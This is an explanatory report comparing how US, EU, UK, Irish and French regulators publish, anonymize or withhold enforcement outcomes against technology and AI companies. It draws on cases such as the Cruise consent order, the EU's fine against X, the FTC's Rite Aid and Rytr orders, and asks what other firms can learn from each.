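# Secret and published enforcement outcomes in technology regulation, and what AI firms learn from each other's failures

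## Enforcement outcomes and the degrees of publicity

A regulator can end an investigation of a technology company with a fine, an order, a binding promise from the company, a formal rebuke, or a decision to do nothing more. Each of these is an enforcement outcome. Regulators publish some outcomes in full, publish others without the company's name, and keep others secret. The choice affects the company under investigation and determines how much other companies can find out about what went wrong.

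In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. A case about how Cruise reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ended in September 2024 with a public *Consent Order*, which sets out the sequence of events, a $1.5 million penalty and the steps Cruise had to take afterwards. By contrast, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, dropped its investigation of a 2020 breach at the airline easyJet that affected more than nine million people because it lacked resources, according to ITPro's *“Limited resources” scupper ICO probe into EasyJet breach*. It took a freedom-of-information request to the ICO for outsiders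 to learn that a deputy commissioner had made the decision.

An engineer at another robotaxi company can simulate the Cruise sequence and check whether her own cars would drive off with a person underneath. A security engineer at another airline gets nothing comparable from the easyJet case, because the regulator published neither a decision on how the attackers got in nor a list of fixes it thought adequate.

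### The life of a case

Cases usually start with a complaint or an incident. Outsiders can easily see a lawsuit or a crash on a city street, but they may see nothing if the only trace is a report the company files with the regulator.

Such an incident report is the company's own account of an event, often written within days, before anyone has decided whether the company broke the law. An enforcement outcome, by contrast, comes months or years later and settles what, if anything, the company must pay or do. The Cruise case includes both. A standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 required Cruise to report the crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day. Cruise filed on October 3 and October 11, and neither narrative mentioned the dragging, although Cruise had given NHTSA the full video before the first filing. The dragging first appeared in a report of November 3. NHTSA asserted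 that Cruise had known about it all along and left it out, and the penalty was for that omission. NHTSA's investigation of the driving system itself stayed open.

More often, a report leads the regulator to ask questions, and the answers persuade it to open a case. Many reports never lead to a case. Regulators can also open a case without a report, as when several US states began investigating Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters, after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide.

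Regulators mostly conduct the next stage, the investigation, in private. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, tells journalists that all its investigations are non-public and that it can confirm one if the company announces it first. However, the FTC (2025) reserves the right to disclose an investigation when it judges that doing so is in the public interest. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), petitions to limit or quash the agency's demands also go on the public record, so a company that formally resists a demand may make the investigation public.

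The FTC's current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic shows how little an agency may disclose while an inquiry is open. On September 30, 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the inquiry existed and declined to say anything else, the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post, which broke the story, said the inquiry had been going on for months. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that the agency had sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

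If investigators think they have found a violation, they put their findings to the company. The FTC does this in a complaint, which its commissioners can issue once they have "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The complaint is public, but its charges are untested. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, told members of the European Parliament that the European Commission could not comment on the findings of open investigations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a study of the Commission's case against the social network X, calls enforcement of that law substantially opaque because few of the legal documents are public.

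The two sides then bargain, which is probably the least visible part of the process. When a company agrees to settle with the FTC, the agency puts the proposed agreement on the public record for 30 days of comment before deciding whether to make it final. Readers can see the proposed terms, but not what the agency's staff first asked for and gave up. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, argue that agencies short of money feel pressure to settle and too often negotiate away their leverage. Outsiders have no good way to check whether that happened in a particular case.

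Whether the outcome is public depends on its type and on national practice. The regulator then monitors whether the company is doing what it agreed to do. NHTSA's order for Cruise, for example, required a report every 90 days on the miles its cars drove in each zip code, its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations, and the safety metrics and thresholds it used to decide whether to expand or cut back. The order also required quarterly meetings with the agency, and it ran for two years, which NHTSA could extend by one. The reports would greatly interest competitors, but the order had no provision for publishing them. Outsiders tend to hear about monitoring when a company fails to comply. If a company violates a final FTC order, for example, the government has to go to federal court to get the civil penalty for each violation.

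### How cases end

Regulators use a confusing range of names for enforcement outcomes, and the names vary by country. Seven types cover most of the outcomes discussed below. They differ in whether the regulator finds a violation, whether the company has to do anything, and whether anyone can enforce the outcome.

A **fine decision** is a regulator's ruling that a company broke the law and must pay a set sum. For example, the ICO fined British Airways £20 million over a data breach. Critics of the easyJet decision quickly compared it with this fine.

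A **consent order** is an order that the company agrees to, usually without admitting a violation, and that the regulator can then enforce. It mainly sets out the remedy, meaning what the company must do or stop doing, as distinct from what it pays. In the Cruise order, NHTSA "asserted" that the reports were deficient, and Cruise agreed to the terms. The same crash also led to a criminal case, which ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but hold off pursuing it while the company keeps to set conditions. In that agreement, according to the US Department of Justice, Cruise did admit responsibility for submitting a false report.

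In a **commitment decision**, the company proposes promises and the regulator makes them binding and closes the case without finding a violation. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has a version of this. legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement* lists commitment agreements with online platforms among the regulator's powers, along with compliance notices and financial sanctions.

An **undertaking** is a written promise from the company to the regulator. In some legal systems, the regulator can take a broken undertaking straight to court, while in others it can only treat the breach as a reason to open a new case.

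A **reprimand** is a formal rebuke without a fine. Unlike a warning, it requires the regulator to have found an infringement under the UK's data protection law, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. Regulators sometimes issue reprimands instead of large fines. The ICO (2025) initially considered fining the Post Office up to £1.094 million for a breach of the personal data of postmasters affected by the scandal over its faulty Horizon accounting software, but reprimanded it instead.

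A **closing letter** tells a company that an investigation is over. The FTC lists 713 such documents on its website and explains that it may close a case because of how much consumers were harmed, its own priorities, or how it wants to use its staff. CDIA (2021), a trade association for credit-reporting companies, repeated the FTC's caution to its members that closing letters do not bind the agency and should not be read as a determination that the company obeyed the law.

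A **private settlement** is a deal between a company and the people suing it. No regulator is a party, so it is not strictly an enforcement outcome, but it can end the public account of an incident just as effectively. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle lawsuits by families who said the chatbots had driven teenagers to suicide or harmed them in other ways (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The companies did not disclose the terms.

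Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why the type of outcome matters. The company voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the service, then went bankrupt. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, warned the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were incomplete and not compulsory, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the planned auction of the platform and the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) gives the auction date as December 1. Voluntary changes like these can be good engineering, but without a binding outcome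 there is no text that a buyer must follow or that a competitor can study.

### A scale of publicity

Most cases are partly public and partly secret, so it is more useful to sort them by which of six things an outsider can find out: that the case exists, who the company is, what the penalty was, what exactly failed, what the company had to change, and whether the change worked.

The ICO's case against Blackbaud, which supplies cloud software for managing customer data, falls between secret and published. Criminals stole data from Blackbaud's servers, and the company paid them a ransom. The ICO issued a reprimand in September 2021 but did not announce it. *UK watchdog's punishment for Blackbaud, Easyjet, other big privacy lawbreakers* (Dissent, 2021) noted that the reprimand came out that winter through a freedom-of-information request. Answering a later request, the ICO (2022) confirmed that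 it had reprimanded Blackbaud, had not fined it, and planned no further action.

| What an outsider can find out | Cruise consent order | Blackbaud reprimand, from the ICO's 2022 reply | Character.AI private settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes |
| The company's name | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes |
| The penalty or payment | $1.5 million | Reprimand, no fine | Undisclosed |
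| The facts of the failure | Yes, mainly about reporting | No | The families' allegations only |
| The text of the remedy | Yes | No | Undisclosed |
| Proof that the remedy worked | Reports go to NHTSA | No | No |

The last three rows contain the information another company could learn from. They are also the easiest to leave out, because a press release with a name and a number already looks like disclosure.

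Even a fully published order can leave out the technical cause of a failure. The Cruise order is about reporting, so its corrective action plan calls for better procedures and training to ensure that future accounts describe what the car did. It doesn't explain why the car moved off after stopping. The explanation most useful to engineers appears instead in a Department of Justice press release about a false report, which says that the detection system had not registered that a person was under the car, and that the car was trying to pull over to the side of the road.

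The six items also do not have to be released in order. The ICO once published a reprimand over biometric data without naming the organization, partly because the case had taken so long. It still published the text so that others could see where an organization had failed and what to do in a similar position. This is anonymized publication, which releases the fourth item without the second. The ICO now normally uses named publication for reprimands, releasing the organization's identity with the outcome, under a policy that Eckersley (2022) announced.

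### Deterring, teaching and producing paperwork

Regulators give two main reasons for publishing enforcement outcomes, to deter violations and to help other organizations learn, and they do not always distinguish between the two. The ICO told Computer Weekly that it had publicized a reprimand over Scotland's Covid app "to deter non-compliance". When it reprimanded the Post Office, the ICO's head of investigations asked other organizations to take notice and "apply its learnings".

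A penalty may make the company that receives it more careful for fear of another (specific deterrence), and it may make other companies more careful for fear of the same treatment (general deterrence). General deterrence requires competitors to know that the regulator acts and that its penalties hurt. Publishing the company's name and the penalty may be enough. The formal models of when this works, and when secrecy might work better, are a separate subject.

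Cross-firm learning, where a company changes its practice because of what it found out about another's failure or remedy, needs different information from deterrence. A large fine can frighten a company without showing it what to fix, and a company can fix a flaw it read about in an anonymous case without fearing punishment. Dropping the easyJet case put both deterrence and learning at risk, though Mike Newman, a security executive quoted by ITPro, objected mainly on grounds of deterrence, since the industry had expected tough enforcement from the ICO after the British Airways fine.

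In the US, if the FTC litigates a consumer protection case in its own administrative court and wins a final order against a practice, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that later do the same thing, provided they actually knew the practice was unlawful. The agency typically proves this knowledge by showing that it sent them the decision or a summary. Sending a company either document therefore informs it of the law and also exposes it to a penalty if it later engages in the practice. This power covers only litigated orders, and companies under investigation often settle.

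Published outcomes may mostly lead other companies to copy paperwork. Cohen and colleagues argue that the FTC's consent orders typically require a "comprehensive" privacy or security program, built around internal monitoring, and leave the product much as it was. The company can then point to the staff it hired and the audits it paid for. Scholars use the term "symbolic compliance" for policies, audits and job titles that show obedience to a rule without reducing the harm it targets. Cohen and colleagues also argue that light penalties embolden competitors. If so, publishing a weak outcome would be worse for deterrence than keeping it secret.

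The paper proposes new enforcement powers, and it argues its point more than it measures it. Outsiders would find it hard to measure anyway, because to tell a real fix from a nominal one, they would need to know whether the harm fell after the remedy took effect. That information is the last item on the scale, and in Cruise's case it went to the regulator every 90 days.

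## What European and British regulators publish

In Europe, how much the public can read about a case depends largely on which law the regulator was enforcing. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the European Commission to publish how its cases against online platforms end. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no general publication requirement, so national authorities have developed their own practices. The UK kept an amended version of the GDPR after Brexit, and its regulator also decides for itself what to publish.

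### The duty in the Digital Services Act

Article 80 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Publication of decisions*, requires the Commission to publish decisions that impose emergency measures, accept commitments, find a violation, set a penalty or rule on a company's plan to fix a violation. The Commission must name the parties and state the "main content" of the decision and any penalties, while taking into account the protection of confidential information.

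Article 80 guarantees that outsiders learn the company's name and the penalty. It covers the facts of the failure and the text of the remedy only as "main content", and the Commission decides how much of them to release. It also sets no deadline for publication.

Earlier steps in a case fall outside Article 80, but the Commission announces many of them, sometimes in useful detail. On December 3, 2026, it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists possible fixes, such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warning signs with banks. Other platforms can start making these fixes now, though Meta has yet to answer the charges and the Commission may still revise its findings.

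Article 80 does not require the European Commission to publish designations either, the decisions that bring a service under the DSA's strictest rules. On November 6, 2026, the Commission's public register of DSA cases still listed the designation decisions for three pornography sites as "not yet available", almost three years after the Commission adopted them. The register gave the same status for the August 31, 2026 decision designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. If the Commission ever fines OpenAI under the DSA or accepts commitments from the company, Article 80 will require it to publish that decision.

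### X and TikTok

On December 5, 2025, the Commission ended two cases about advertising repositories, the searchable archives of ads that large platforms must keep. It fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, for a poor repository, misleading blue checkmarks and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. It accepted commitments from TikTok and did not fine the company.

X's case began in December 2023, and the Commission sent the company its preliminary findings in July 2024. The cover of the 183-page final decision was marked "SENSITIVE" and carried an instruction to destroy copies by shredding or secure deletion. On January 28, 2026, the Republican majority of the US House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed the document, put it online. *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported that EU DisinfoLab, a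 research group, had asked the Commission for the decision three weeks earlier. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission publishes all its decisions, but only after checking them for confidential material.

The Commission published its own version, 181 pages long, in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). This was five and a half months after the fine. For almost four of those months, the full reasoning was available only from politicians who called the decision censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, describe the politicians' copy as inconsistently redacted.

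The decision describes in detail what went wrong, and Fabbri (2026) picks out many of the details in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Anyone searching X's ad repository had to choose one country, one advertiser and a time period, and couldn't search by what an ad said or who had paid for it. The tool then made the user's browser check for updates 100 times, at two seconds each, so even an empty report took three minutes and 20 seconds. In a sample of ads shown to French users, only 58% appeared in the repository. As of May 2024, X had also rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for data. Another platform could test its own systems for most of these faults without help from X or the Commission.

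A competitor could also learn which defenses fail. X argued that the law was new and vague, and pointed to its independent audit. The European Commission answered in *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) that novelty may reduce a fine but does not rule one out, and that it need not take an audit's outcome at face value. The Commission also considered changes X made to its checkmarks between May and September 2025 and concluded that they did not appear to end the violation, which would matter to a competitor planning a similar change.

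The Commission published 181 pages on the violation but much less on the remedy. For the repository, the decision lists five changes that X should consider, including searches that combine several criteria, results on X's own pages and access for outside software without technical or contractual barriers. But X had to write the plan itself. The Commission accepted it in July 2026 and described it in a few paragraphs in the announcement *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission responded by clarifying "several points" for X to consider, which the announcement does not list. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then give the Commission an independent audit, so nobody yet knows whether it will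 work.

In TikTok's case, by contrast, the remedy is fairly clear but the failure is not. TikTok promised to show each ad in full as users saw it, including the links, and to update its ad repository within 24 hours. It also promised to publish the targeting criteria advertisers chose, with aggregated data on the people reached, and to add search options. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* gives deadlines of two to 12 months, depending on the promise. The formal notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on March 13, 2026, just over three months after the decision, and binds TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026).

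The Commission never decided whether TikTok broke the law. Lacourt (2025), in *European Commission preliminarily findings*, reported its provisional view of May 2025 that the repository fell short, and that view will stay provisional. Under Article 71 of the DSA, set out in Prighter's *Commitments*, the Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if TikTok breaks its commitments, or if the information behind the decision was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Without a ruling, another platform reading the 24-hour promise can't tell whether the law requires that speed or TikTok simply offered it. The X decision helps a little, because there the Commission did rule on the repository duty.

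Commitments can also be too vague for other firms to copy. In June 2025, AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, made a long list of commitments, including a "user-friendly option" for controlling personalized recommendations. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, objected that this commitment set no measurable goal and noted that the announcement left open whether AliExpress had given the Commission more detailed commitments in confidence. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on whether AliExpress keeps its commitments.

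Commitment decisions are about as common as fines. The register listed three of each as of November 6, 2026, and on November 30 the Commission accepted a fourth set of commitments, from Meta, on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The register links to the full decision behind Temu's €200 million fine of May 2026, but has only a press release for AliExpress's €550 million fine of July.

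The evidence behind the decisions mostly stays secret. Fabbri argues that business secrets are a weak excuse for this in X's case, since researchers without inside access could have reproduced much of what the Commission found. The Commission also refused to assess whether X's report on its own risks could be released, relying on a general presumption against disclosing such reports. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticized the refusal and disagreed that any such presumption applied. The Commission declined to follow her recommendation, which was not binding.

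### The Digital Markets Act

Article 44 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the market power of the largest platforms, contains a nearly identical duty to publish decisions. According to Prighter's *Publication of decisions*, the names, the main content and the penalties must again be published, and the article sets no deadline.

The Commission has published a decision more quickly at least once. It fined Apple €500 million on April 23, 2025 over its App Store rules and released the full text about five weeks later, according to Jackson's *Apple Faces New Penalties as EU Publishes Full Antitrust Decision* (2025). In the public version, *Case DMA.100109* (European Commission, 2025), square brackets mark each passage that the Commission removed or replaced with a summary, so readers can see where the gaps are. MLex's *EU publishes Meta's non-compliance decision over DMA* reports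 the release of a second decision, on Meta's offer of a choice between paying and accepting tracking. The Commission prepared that public version with Meta. Negotiating redactions with the company takes time, which presumably also explains part of the wait in the X case.

### Ireland

The GDPR requires data protection authorities to publish an annual report on their work, but not to publish each decision. Ireland's practice matters most for technology companies because many of them have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) their lead regulator for the whole EU.

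Most complaints that reach the DPC from across the EU end in a settlement between the person who complained and the company. In 2025 the DPC concluded 208 cross-border complaints and reported 163 of them (78%) as amicably resolved, about the same share as in 2024 (115 of 145). Only six of the 2025 complaints ended in decisions, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson.

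According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), details of these settlements appear on the website of the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's privacy regulators coordinate. The settlements are therefore not quite secret, though critics often describe them that way. But they don't include a ruling on whether the company's general practice was lawful. The company answers only one person's request, so the next person has to start again.

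A high settlement rate does not prove that companies are hiding wrongdoing, however. The DPC finds that most complaints about access to personal data, its largest category, stem from another problem, such as a soured employment relationship, a quarrel over money or poor customer service. A settlement may suit these complainants well, and other companies would learn little from a ruling.

When the DPC does find a violation, it often publishes a lesson for other organizations. Its annual report names Vodafone in a reprimand for leaving a request about a wrongly recorded email address unanswered for two years. The report explains that a contractor had failed to pass on five further requests, and adds a "key takeaway." The DPC also publishes some cases without naming the company. In September 2025 the broadcaster RTÉ reported that a company it didn't name was selling precise location data from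 phones in Ireland. The DPC identified the company and persuaded it to suspend its processing of Irish users' location data. Other data brokers can learn from the report that the DPC objects to the practice, but because the company isn't named, the people whose locations were for sale don't find out who sold them.

In 2023, Ireland added Section 26A to its Data Protection Act, which allows the DPC to classify information from its proceedings as confidential and makes disclosing it a criminal offense. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, objected that this would gag complainants and shield large technology companies and the regulator from criticism. So did noyb, the Austrian privacy organization that has brought many of the best-known complaints. The government and the DPC said the section protects commercially sensitive information and fair procedure while a case is open.

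An earlier dispute shows that both sides have a point. In October 2021 noyb published a draft DPC decision that proposed fining Facebook between €28 million and €36 million and largely accepted the company's legal basis for personalized advertising. Other European regulators objected, and the final decision, announced in January 2023, rejected that legal basis and set the fine at €210 million. The DPC could fairly argue that a draft is not a ruling and that early release prejudices the parties. But the leak also let the public see how much the lead regulator disagreed with its colleagues while criticism could still matter. If the DPC classified a similar draft as confidential today, publishing it could be a crime.

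### France

The sanctions panel of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, decides in each case whether to publish its decision. French courts regard publication as an additional sanction that must be proportionate to the violation. When the CNIL publishes a decision, it names the company but usually removes the name after two years, leaving the facts and legal reasoning online. This seems sensible because it limits the damage to the company's reputation while keeping the decision useful, although the name can still appear in search results and news articles.

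France's data protection authority, the CNIL, never publicly names many of the organizations it acts against. The law bars it from naming those it fines under its simplified procedure, which covers easier cases and caps fines at €20,000. Of the 87 sanctions it imposed in 2024, 69 came through that procedure. The CNIL also issued 180 formal notices that year, ordering organizations to comply by a deadline. It keeps most of these notices private and closes the file if the organization complies.

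The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, can publish a notice when it wants others to know about it. In December 2021 it publicly ordered Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the internet, to stop collecting images of people in France. Clearview did not answer, and in October 2022 the CNIL publicly fined it €20 million. Other companies scraping faces could read both documents. The CNIL used publicity more systematically in its campaign on cookie banners, and researchers have measured that campaign's effect on other websites.

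The CNIL publishes fines quickly once the panel has decided to make them public. On September 1, 2025, it fined Google €325 million and the fashion retailer Shein €150 million, both over cookies, and it published the fines on September 3.

### The United Kingdom

The ICO has no general duty to publish its enforcement outcomes either. Its 2022 policy is to publish reprimands unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security or the risk of harming another investigation.

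The policy began during a trial in which the ICO, from June 2022, mostly stopped fining public bodies. The ICO argued that a fine on a hospital or council takes money from the people the breach has already harmed. It relied largely on published reprimands instead.

The ICO reviewed the policy's first two years in December 2024 and decided to continue it. Public bodies had told it that publication was an effective deterrent, chiefly because they feared for their reputation and because a public reprimand got the attention of senior managers. Central government departments described changes they had made in response. Awareness was lower in the rest of the public sector, which is a serious weakness because the policy depends on other organizations noticing the reprimands. The review is also weak evidence that data protection improved, since it relied on what officials said about their own behavior,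 and officials have an incentive to tell the regulator that its reprimands are working.

### How Ireland handled AI training

The DPC's two best-known interventions on generative AI ended without a ruling. Both concerned whether a company may train AI models on what Europeans have posted publicly on its social network.

In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using European users' posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1, 2024. In September X made that agreement permanent and the DPC dropped the case. Neither the court nor the DPC had ruled on whether the training was lawful. The public learned the outcome from press releases and court reporting.

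The DPC dealt with Meta without going to court. After private discussions with the regulator, Meta paused its plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024 and revised it over the following year. On May 21, 2025, days before the training began, the DPC published a statement listing the changes. Meta had given users clearer notices, more time to object and an easier form for doing so. It had also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output. The DPC required Meta to report that October on how well the safeguards worked.

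Another AI developer could use that list as a rough guide to what the DPC would tolerate. But the list was not an approval, and it didn't show, as a decision would, which changes the law required, which ones Meta volunteered, and how the DPC had weighed users' interests against Meta's. Italy's regulator acted much more publicly on ChatGPT, issuing formal orders and later a fine.

To get the general question answered, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which the Board published in December 2024. The opinion explains when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous, how a developer can argue that it has a legitimate interest in the data, and how unlawful training may affect a model's later use. Other firms could probably learn more from it than from either settlement, because it applies to every developer and includes the Board's reasoning. However,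 it names no company and doesn't establish whether X or Meta met the test.

In April 2025 the DPC publicly opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train generative AI. The DPC concluded four large inquiries that year, but this was not one of them. Unlike the undertaking, a formal inquiry ends in a decision on whether the company broke the law.

### Duties, habits and delays

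None of these regulators has a fixed legal deadline for publishing a full decision, so the delays given below are based on individual cases and recent practice.

| Regulator and law | Legal duty to publish outcomes | Usual practice | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA | Yes: names, main content, penalties | Press release at once, redacted text later | About three months for TikTok, five and a half for X |
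| European Commission, DMA | Yes: names, main content, penalties | Press release at once, redacted text later | About five weeks for Apple |
| Ireland's DPC, GDPR | No general duty in the GDPR | Names companies in major decisions; most cross-border complaints end in settlements | Days for the announcement of a large fine, often longer for the text |
| France's CNIL, GDPR | No; the sanctions panel chooses | Names companies in major cases, usually for two years; keeps most formal notices private | Days, once the panel has chosen publicity |
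| UK's ICO, UK GDPR | No general duty | Names organizations in fines and most reprimands | Usually days or weeks |

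## What regulators in the United States and Asia publish

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) normally publishes its complaint and proposed order on the day it announces a settlement, whereas outsiders waited months for the text in the EU's case against X. Outsiders learn much less about what happened before the FTC's announcement and what the company does afterwards.

### The FTC before and after an order

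An FTC investigation can end in a complaint and an order, in a closing letter, or without any announcement. Because the agency generally keeps its investigations non-public, one that it drops without a closing letter may leave no public trace. Cohen and colleagues accept that secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting the agency's strategy and not prejudging guilt, but object that it also lets an agency drop a strong case without anyone second-guessing the decision.

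A company that settles also gives up its right to have a court review the order, so the published facts remain the agency's version.

In principle, the public can also read companies' compliance reports. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists them as part of the FTC's public record, along with consent orders and closing letters. But when filing a report, a company can request confidential treatment for material in it, and the agency withholds that material until its general counsel has ruled. Trade secrets and confidential commercial information are exempt from mandatory disclosure, and a report on how a company protects data may contain a lot of both.

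A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to commission an outside assessment of its privacy practices every two years. The FTC released three of these assessments with dozens of pages blanked out, Fortune (2019) reported. The accounting firm PwC had concluded that the privacy program was working, but the redactions covered much of its account of Facebook's privacy measures and the results of its own tests. PwC wrote the 2017 assessment after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group that obtained a redacted copy. Outsiders couldn't tell whether PwC had missed the problem or described it in the redacted text.

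The FTC received more than 60 requests for records on Facebook's compliance in 2018 and 2019, according to the court ruling in *Block & Leviton LLP v. Federal Trade Commission*. After Facebook paid $5 billion to settle with the agency in 2019, a new assessor, Protiviti, wrote a 230-page report that found "gaps and weaknesses" in the company's privacy program. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the released copy left out the full explanation of those weaknesses. Another social network reading it could learn that Facebook had fallen short but not where.

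### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a large drugstore chain, produced one of the agency's most detailed orders on AI. The FTC accused the company of using facial recognition in hundreds of stores without reasonable precautions. It alleged that between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid compared shoppers with a database of people it believed were shoplifters or "dishonest", and made employees follow and sometimes humiliate customers it had wrongly identified. The Record noted that the FTC did not name the two outside companies that helped build the database. Another retailer therefore couldn't tell from the case whether it had hired the same companies.

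Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Because the company was bankrupt, a bankruptcy judge had to approve the deal before a federal court entered the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) that February. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. It gave the company 45 days to delete the images it had used and any algorithms derived from them, and 60 days to identify the outside companies that had received this material, send them the complaint and the order, and instruct them to delete the material.

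The most useful part for other companies is the set of conditions for any biometric surveillance system that Rite Aid might use in the future:

- It must test the system before launch and every year afterwards, under conditions that closely match those in its stores, using people who have agreed to take part.
- It must measure how often the system is wrong and whether the error rate varies by race, sex, age or disability.
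- It must review its database of faces or other biometric samples every month and remove any that have caused two or more errors.
- It must normally notify people when it acts against them because of a match, and answer their complaints.
- It must not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

A competitor could fairly easily turn the FTC's Rite Aid order into a checklist. This was partly the purpose. According to a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Rite Aid Action Puts AI Facial Recognition Users on Notice* (2023), industry should treat the order as "a baseline" for its own programs. Lawyers often read FTC orders as informal case law.

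However, the order sets no maximum error rate, and it doesn't require Rite Aid to publish its test results. The company's annual risk assessments go to its board. Outside assessors examine only information security, not whether the biometric system works. Rite Aid had to send the FTC a redacted copy of the first security assessment for public release, but it keeps the later ones unless the agency asks for them. Freedom-of-information law covers only records that an agency holds, so outsiders can't use it to get an assessment that the FTC never requested.

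Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left, so nobody will find out how well the testing plan would have worked there.

### The withdrawal of the Rytr order

The FTC can also withdraw an order after other companies have read it. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr as part of Operation AI Comply, a sweep against five companies. It argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive people, because the tool could produce detailed reviews from very little input. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for generating reviews. The commissioners approved the order that December over the dissents of Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the next month, and Melissa Holyoak.

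On December 22, 2025, the FTC set the whole order aside with Rytr's consent. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commission said that the original complaint described users who had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but did not allege that anyone had published a false one or that Rytr knew of any such use. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The commission concluded that Rytr had not broken the law, so the order protected nobody and unduly burdened AI innovation.

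In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that placed such a burden on AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the reversal as the agency's first action under that plan.

Other AI companies probably learned more about the law from the withdrawal than from the settlement, because the commission described three situations in which it can hold a toolmaker responsible for its customers' deception and explained why Rytr's case fitted none of them. But a company that had removed a similar feature because of the 2024 order had followed a rule that was withdrawn a year later. Companies now have reason to wonder how long other AI orders will last, particularly those that restrict what a product can do.

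The FTC is still pursuing AI cases. Its Rytr decision cites the January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", as an example of enforcement that will continue. In August 2025 it finalized an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). False claims about what an AI product can do remain a much safer basis for a case than the possibility that someone will misuse it.

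### How many investigations stay secret

There is no good public count of FTC technology investigations that end without a public announcement. The best measure of a similar gap comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2021) uses previously secret records of investigations that the SEC closed between 2000 and 2017. The records cover nearly 13,000 investigations, according to the Foster School of Business' *Undisclosed Investigations*. Companies initially disclosed only 19% of these.

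Many of the hidden cases were important. Blackburne and colleagues found that company insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock around undisclosed investigations, especially those with the worst outcomes, and profited from the sales. Knowledge at Wharton reported that shares in the sportswear company Under Armour fell 19% in a day in 2019, when the press revealed that the SEC was investigating the company. By then, Under Armour had been answering the agency's questions for more than two years.

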